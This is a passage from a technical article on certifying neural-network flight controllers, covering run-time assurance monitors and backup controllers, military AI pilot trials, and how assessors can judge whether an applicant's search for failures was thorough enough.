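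Angle of attack is harder because a gust changes it at once. At 70 m/s, the 8 m/s gust adds 6.5 degrees, so the backup has to take over before the gust arrives, at an angle of no more than 8.5 degrees. If the nose is rising at 4 degrees per second and the backup needs a quarter of a second to stop it, the threshold drops to about 7.5 degrees. That threshold would prevent the failure that the search found. But the heavy aeroplane already needs 6.5 degrees for level flight at this speed, so the backup would take over after small, harmless disturbances. At 130 m/s the same gust adds only 3.5 degrees, and the threshold could be 11.5 degrees.

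Computing these predictions takes time too. Henzinger and colleagues work out how far ahead a monitor must look. Suppose it reads the sensors every $\varepsilon$ seconds, takes up to $\varepsilon$ to reach a verdict, and the backup needs $h_B$ seconds for its rescue. The monitor then has to look ahead by

$$2\varepsilon + h_B .$$

The monitor takes one $\varepsilon$ to produce a verdict, and that verdict must stay valid for another $\varepsilon$ until the next one arrives. If readings come every 0.1 seconds and a rescue takes two seconds, the monitor must look 2.2 seconds ahead.

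Their monitor runs a reachability analysis over that time, then checks a barrier certificate only over the resulting set. This takes far less work than checking the certificate over the whole domain and doesn't require access to the controller's weights. The monitor raises some false alarms because the computed set is larger than the true one. The guarantee fails if the real motion can leave the computed set.

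#### A system in service

The US Air Force has flown an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, on its F-16s since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path an automatic recovery would take, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and takes over only when it can no longer delay the recovery. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after the student pilot lost consciousness.

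Auto GCAS has the structure described above, but it contains no neural network, and the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly. That ranking reduces the protection it gives in some cases. A backup for a network has no pilot to satisfy, so its designers can accept more needless interventions, as long as each one is safe.

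#### The safeguard can fail too

With run-time assurance, the applicant must show that the monitor catches every dangerous mistake the network makes and that the backup recovers from it, rather than that the network never makes one. Suppose the learned controller alone would break the limit once in 10,000 flight hours and the target is once in a billion. The safeguard may then miss at most one in 100,000 of these failures. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes 300,000 simulated failures of the network, all of them caught. Random simulation needs three billion flight hours to produce that many, the same number needed without a safeguard. Run-time assurance helps mainly because the backup has few equations and no trained weights, so engineers can use proofs and conventional clearance methods on it.

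Even with a backup controller, developers still have to search the complete system, because the backup takes over in unusual states, with the nose already rising or the speed too low. Safeguards can also fail. The searches described earlier found near-collisions that the collision-avoidance system ACAS X failed to prevent and one that the prototype ACAS Xu networks caused.

Needless intervention can do more harm than the failure it is meant to prevent. On the Boeing 737 MAX, conventional software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, that sensor was wrong, and MCAS acted more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise the nose. That crash and a second one in 2019 killed 346 people. A search for failures in the commuter aeroplane's monitor should therefore include faulty sensor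 readings as well as gusts.

Repeated switching can also happen without a fault. The backup lowers the nose to 6 degrees, the learned controller resumes control and overshoots, and the monitor switches to the backup again. A common remedy is to return control to the learned controller only after the aeroplane has been well inside the limit for several seconds. To find needless switches, the engineers can fly each case with and without the safeguard, using the same gusts, and look for flights that go worse with it.

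A gentler design changes the learned controller's command only as much as necessary. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, use such a safety filter on a simulated uncrewed aeroplane. At each step, it applies the command $u$ that solves

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety limits},$$

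where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command before filtering. The limits include 30 degrees of roll and pitch. A conventional controller flies the aeroplane, and a learned component corrects for errors in the aerodynamic model.

The filter kept the aeroplane inside its limits, but when it held the aeroplane back, the learned component treated the resulting difference in motion as an aerodynamic error and increased its corrections until they reached their preset bounds. Raguse and colleagues warn that this could make the closed loop less stable. They solved the problem by subtracting the filter's changes from the learned component's target motion. The demonstration covers a single flight scenario, and the filter's guarantee assumes known bounds on how large the aerodynamic errors are and how fast they change.

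### Learned controllers that already fly

Military test organisations do not need a civil certificate for their aircraft, and they have let learned controllers fly fighters with people on board. They rely on run-time assurance, with a pilot as the last backup.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. AI agents began flying it in 2023 in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, under a programme of the defence research agency DARPA, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also automatically returns control to its normal flight computer if the experimental software exceeds preset limits.

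Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, in May 2024 while it pursued another jet at more than 550 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers about 740 metres in three seconds, a plausible time for a pilot to notice a fault and take over. A human backup therefore works only when the aircraft is high up and far from other aircraft, so it would be of little use to the commuter aeroplane 30 metres above a runway.

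The X-62A flew again with AI agents in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor instead of simulated targets. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school's statement as reproduced by EIN Presswire, reports that a parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep the aircraft within operating limits set by its users. That programme also installed an agent from an outside supplier, and such rules are more important when the school has not trained the agent itself.

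For certification, these flights are weak evidence about the agents. Even if nothing went wrong in any of the 27 intercepts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure would be about one in ten per intercept. The flights are better evidence that engineers can contain an agent well enough to test it.

Sweden has taken a similar route with the Gripen E, a fighter in production. Its manufacturer, Saab (2025), announced three flights in which Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, took control of the aircraft during simulated combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take over if needed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. The opponent on the third flight was a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air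 Engagements*.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports instead that the first two runs took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Saab's own announcement is the more direct source. The difference matters for safety because a pilot who carries out each command can refuse a bad one, whereas a safety pilot has to notice the command's effect and recover.

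Saab has since flown its own agent on the Gripen E, without a dedicated experimental aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. The company expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. РБК-Україна's *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E* dates the announcement to 3 November 2026 and mentions millions of simulated flight hours in training. Those hours do not support a $3/n$ limit on the failure rate, because that limit requires a fixed controller and the agents changed as they trained.

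## What a search requirement could say and how to judge it met

Suppose the applicant has retrained the commuter aeroplane's controller, searched again for failures and found none. Neither EASA's guidance nor the FAA's approach requires such a search, and neither gives an assessor a way to judge whether it was good enough. A future rule could require an activity, an outcome or a proof.

### Three forms of requirement

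#### An activity

A search requirement might read: "The applicant shall search the closed loop for failures over the whole operating domain by two different methods, with at least a million simulated flights each, and shall account for every failure found." The applicant would account for a failure by showing that it has removed the cause or by explaining why the failure can remain. It would also file the search plan, the comparison of the simulator with flight data, a log of every simulated flight, and the starting state and random seeds of each failure, so that the assessor can replay the failure.

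This is feasible for any controller that runs in a simulator, including a large network trained by reinforcement learning. But an applicant can comply without learning much, because nearly all of a million flights could fall near one harmless minimum, like the one near 8 degrees where the first run on the commuter aeroplane got stuck.

#### An outcome

An outcome rule might read: "The applicant shall show, with 95% confidence, that the controller breaks the 15-degree limit less than once in 100,000 flight hours." The applicant would file its probability model for gusts and starting states, the records behind that model, the test flights, and the estimates from other plausible gust models.

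That limit is the target for a major failure condition. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a controller meets it takes 36 million simulated 30-second flights without a failure, or about an hour on a thousand processors. The target for a hazardous condition takes a hundred times as many flights, or about four days on the same processors. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle if the simulator is fast. The easiest way to comply in form only is to choose a gust model with too few strong gusts, because there are hardly any records to check it against. An outcome rule therefore suits controllers with moderate targets and well-recorded disturbances.

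#### A proof

A third rule might read: "The applicant shall prove that no starting state and gust in the declared region can lead to a breach." The applicant would file the region, the equations of motion, the network's weights and a proof certificate that independent software can check. Such a proof is feasible for small networks with few uncertain variables, and for some controllers that round their inputs.

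An applicant could technically comply by declaring a small region for the proof to cover. Even a proof that covers 80% of the range of each of the commuter aeroplane's eight variables covers only $0.8^8$, or 17%, of the operating domain. The rule should therefore make the applicant report the share of the domain that the proof covers and search the rest for failures.

### What existing proposals ask about worst cases

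#### Requirements by level

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose requirements for uses that range from crew allocation to attitude control. They assign each use a level from A to D according to how severe its worst foreseeable effect is and how much authority the software has. An applicant must also meet the requirements of all lower levels. Those on hazards and risk are:

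| Level | Testing | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| D | A declaration that the application is robust and that tests cover a fair number of cases | None |
| C | Extensive tests over the expected range of operations | None |
| B | As for C | Protection against rare events |
| A | Extensive tests over all ranges of operation and worst-case scenarios | Prediction of future hazards and of states or actions outside the tested range |

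Ribeiro and colleagues also want simulations of rare events before deployment, but they don't specify a search method, a number of flights or a test of whether the applicant has found the worst case. Level A requires an activity but doesn't define how to measure its success.

At levels A and B, the requirement for a controller that is a table is an analysis of every state and action. A network must operate only in combinations of state and action that the applicant has already tested. Taken literally, this would ground the commuter aeroplane, because its airspeed and angle of attack would practically never match a tested flight exactly. The requirement for networks is workable only if the controller rounds its inputs or the applicant can justify treating nearby states as equivalent.

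The rule on updates could discourage searching. Any change to a level A controller starts a new certification, so an applicant that finds a failure late has to begin again. An applicant free to decide how long to search would therefore have a reason to stop early, which a compulsory search of fixed size would prevent.

#### A test plan that developers cannot see

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which takes an existing method for building safety arguments and adapts it to reinforcement learning. Under AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes a verification plan to find out whether and when the controller fails, and the developers cannot see the plan while they build the controller.

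The demonstration uses a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The developers' 1,000 random trials met all three requirements. The independent team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 trials and analysed it with a model checker, a program that calculates whether a model has stated properties.

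| | Required | Random trials | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones, in steps | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

In the targeted trials, the controller failed two requirements that it had met in the random trials. The drop to 57.6% could be chance, since the standard error with 250 trials is about three percentage points, but the increase in time spent in unsafe zones is much larger. The model checker did not detect the problem because it averaged over all starting positions, so using a formal method did not make the check stricter.

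Under the written requirement, the vehicle must also not stay in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps, but the team compared only the average, 15.5 steps, with that limit. Many missions could still have exceeded it. An assessor would also need the longest time and a search for the mission that produces it.

#### NASA's list of evidence

In their NASA report, Agogino and colleagues accept statistical testing on samples when a failure would have minor effects, but they consider random testing insufficient for a component that may be well trained. They think tests of extreme and corner cases are necessary but can be incomplete, and that testers who are too close to the developers can bias the results. They recommend adaptive stress testing as an independent complement, because it explores the system from its requirements without relying on what the developers expect to go wrong.

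They also suggest setting performance bounds so that the component fails its requirements less often than its safety target allows, which is an outcome requirement. They leave the question of how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality to a later revision. NASA already has tools for such work. Its *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* describes AdaStress, which uses reinforcement learning to identify rare events, and SYSAI, which uses statistical learning to identify safe regions of operation.

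### How an assessor can test the search

#### Planting known faults

An assessor cannot see what a search missed in the real controller, but can test the search on controllers with known faults. For example, the assessor could make 20 copies of the commuter aeroplane's controller and, in each, offset the elevator command in one small region of states by enough to cause a stall there. The applicant's search program would then be run on each copy with the same budget of a million flights, which takes about half an hour on a thousand processors.

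If the search finds all 20 planted faults, the 95% lower limit on its recovery rate is $0.05^{1/20}$, or 86%. That limit applies only to faults like the planted ones, and almost any search will find a fault that affects one flight in a hundred. The assessor should therefore include some faults as rare as the commuter aeroplane's original failure and report the recovery rate for each fault frequency.

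*Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues for planting faults in ordinary software. It treats the number of planted faults that tests miss as an ordinal measure of the defects that remain, so a higher number indicates more defects but not how many. The argument depends on the hypothesis that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones. This may not hold for flaws that training leaves in thousands of weights. Earlier versions of the same network are a useful addition to planted faults because they have real failures, some of which engineers already know.

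#### Using a second searcher

An independent team can search the same controller with a different method and a different description of the gusts. The failures that only this team finds directly measure what the applicant missed. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) uses this idea to compare fuzzers, which are programs that test software with large numbers of generated inputs. It measures each fuzzer against a pool of every bug that at least one of them found. The pool is incomplete, but this causes the same error for every fuzzer, so the ranking still holds.

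#### Measuring coverage

A log of the flights shows which parts of the operating domain the search visited. Suppose the assessor divides each of the eight variables into ten intervals and asks for at least one flight in every combination of four variables' intervals. There are 70 ways to choose four variables, each with 10,000 combinations, so full coverage takes at least 10,000 flights. One of these combinations contains most of the states in which the original controller failed, but a random flight in it has only about a 5% chance of meeting all the conditions for failure. Coverage is therefore more useful for finding parts of the domain that the search missed than for showing that a region is safe.

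Coverage of the requirement also matters. A million flights that never exceed an angle of attack of 12 degrees would all satisfy the applicant's rule on recovering from higher angles, but none would test the recovery. Agogino and colleagues describe a measure called FLIP that would reveal this gap. For each condition in the rule, FLIP requires a test that shows how that condition helps to satisfy the rule. One of these tests would be a flight that exceeds 12 degrees and then recovers.

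#### Estimating what further flights would reveal

*STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see. The tester sorts test runs into kinds of behaviour and counts the kinds $f_1$ that occurred exactly once in $n$ runs. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind is then

$$U \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 50 kinds of behaviour each occurred exactly once in 100,000 random flights, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next flight shows a new kind is 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no flight has failed, this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. For random flights, the $3/n$ rule gives a tighter limit of 0.003%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether a search is still finding new behaviour when it stops.

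A directed search doesn't draw its flights at random, which undermines the estimate. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier research in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk when fuzzing used feedback from earlier runs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) instead extrapolates from the most extreme results so far. For the commuter aeroplane, this would mean predicting the smallest margin from the small margins already found. A prediction made after the first search would have described only the flights that started near 8 degrees and missed the failure at 0 degrees.

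#### Fixing the budget and qualifying the tools

The applicant should file the number of flights, the random seeds and the definition of failure before the search begins. Suppose a single run of the search has a 60% chance of finding a real failure. An applicant that makes five runs has a 92% chance that at least one finds no real failure, and could submit only that run. The log must therefore include every run, and the applicant must not stop early because the results look good.

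Errors in the search program matter most when it finds no failures. Anyone can check a reported failure by replaying it, but a report of no failures could come from a program that counts crashed simulations as passes. DO-178C already requires developers to qualify a tool that replaces a verification step if nobody checks its output. Planted faults also help here, because they test every step from the choice of gusts to the calculation of the margin.

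### Estimating the number of failures that two searches missed

With two independent searches, an assessor can also estimate how many failure types both missed. Suppose the first search finds 40 distinct types of failure in a controller and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. Together they found $40 + 30 - 24 = 46$.

The second search found 24 of the first one's 40 types, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the types that exist, its 30 types imply a total of 50. In general,

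$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found and $m$ is the number in common. The estimate therefore suggests that four types remain.

Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied its use for software defects. For deciding whether to inspect a document again, they favour a variant by Chapman that still works when the inspectors have nothing in common. It gives almost the same answer here:

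$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{25} - 1 \approx 49.8.$$

#### Why the estimate misses rare types

The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that each search finds every type of failure equally easily, though one search may be better than the other overall. Real failures are not all equally easy to find. For example, a failure that needs a precisely timed gust at one airspeed is hard for almost any search to find.

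Suppose the controller has the 50 types above and another 20 that each search has only a 1% chance of finding. On average, the rare types add 0.2 to each search's count and almost nothing to the overlap. The assessor would most likely get the same counts of 40, 30 and 24 and again estimate 50 types. But there are 70, and the searches have missed 24 of them instead of four.

If $a$ and $b$ are the two searches' chances of finding a given type, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages over all $N$ types, the estimate is roughly

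$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)}.$$

When the same types are hard for both searches, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. A second search with different strengths reduces the covariance. If it were best at the types that the first search finds hardest, the estimate would be too high, which is a safer error. But if both searches use the same description of gusts, neither can find a failure that the description rules out, and the estimate does not include it.

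El-Emam and Laitenberger measured the effect by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects. Each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. They simulated each case 1,000 times.

| Easy defects | Hard defects | Median estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 29 |
| 20 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 |

The estimate is close to the number of easy defects and includes almost none of the hard ones. With 30 hard defects, the formula usually gave no estimate, because the inspectors had found no defects in common. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and they improve it with a correction based on experience. An assessor of learned flight controllers has few past projects on which to base such a correction.

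The count also depends on how engineers group failures into types. Broader groups increase the overlap and lower the estimate of how many types remain unfound. Someone who doesn't know which search found each failure should therefore do the grouping. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If the two searches had only five types in common, the same formula would give a total of 240 types, and the assessor would know that neither search was close to finished.

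### Objections to requiring a search

#### A clean search proves nothing

A clean search is still evidence, and planted faults show how strong. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the controller has a particular kind of fault, and the search finds 90% of planted faults of that kind. After a clean search, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

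If the search finds a fault only 1% of the time, a clean search lowers the chance that the fault is present from 50% to 49.7%. So the objection is right about the faults that are hardest to find. It is a good reason to reject a clean search as the only evidence for a controller whose failure could be catastrophic, but not a reason to skip the search.

#### Every large domain contains some failure

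There are some failures that no controller could prevent, as the 12 m/s gust example showed. A rule that allowed no failures would therefore reject every controller, or encourage applicants to search badly. A better rule would require an explanation for each failure found.

To show that a failure was unavoidable, the applicant could give an optimiser the whole gust in advance and have it search for elevator movements that keep the aeroplane within the limit. If it finds any, a better controller might have prevented the failure, and the applicant has to correct the fault or justify leaving it. If it finds none, the controller is probably not at fault, but the danger still belongs in the safety assessment.

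An applicant could use this to dismiss any inconvenient failure as too improbable. The assessor should accept that claim only if it is backed by data on how often the conditions occur, and should never accept it for an avoidable failure with catastrophic effects.

#### Applicants will train against the prescribed search

Developers will train controllers against the required search. This can help, but the same search cannot then serve as the final test. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2026) proposes standardised perturbation testing as part of a framework for qualifying reinforcement learning. Standard tests make controllers easier to compare, but developers can prepare controllers for them without making them any better at handling other disturbances.

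A rule could instead specify what the search must achieve, such as finding a set share of planted faults, and have an independent team run the final search from a hidden plan, as in AMLAS-RL. The team would need a new plan after each failed attempt. This would make certification slower and less predictable, and authorities would have to pay for the expertise or charge applicants for it.

#### Conventional control laws do not face this requirement

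Manufacturers already search conventional control laws for worst cases during clearance, although the rules do not prescribe the kind of search described here. They can also trace a conventional law's equations to requirements, which they cannot do for a network's weights. A stricter search of the network makes up for some of that missing evidence.

A search requirement that applied only to learned controllers could keep a safer controller out of service. If a learned controller fails in 10 types of situation and the conventional one it would replace fails in 20, rejecting the learned one may leave passengers worse off. The applicant should run the same search on both and compare how severe and frequent the failures are, since the number of types alone does not measure risk. The fairest rule would apply to any flight control law whose developers cannot trace its behaviour to requirements,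 whether or not it contains a neural network.

#### Process rules age quickly

A rule that named today's best optimiser or required a million flights would soon be out of date. Authorities can put the goal into the rule and the methods into guidance, which is easier to revise. Paul, Prince and colleagues do something similar in a report for the FAA. They base the safety argument on "overarching properties", a small set of general properties that the finished product must have, and try the approach on an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway.

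General goals leave more to assessors' judgment, so two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Requiring a search to find a set share of planted faults would narrow that discretion without prescribing a search method. But the planted faults would need to be replaced regularly, because developers would otherwise tune their search programs to find the old ones.
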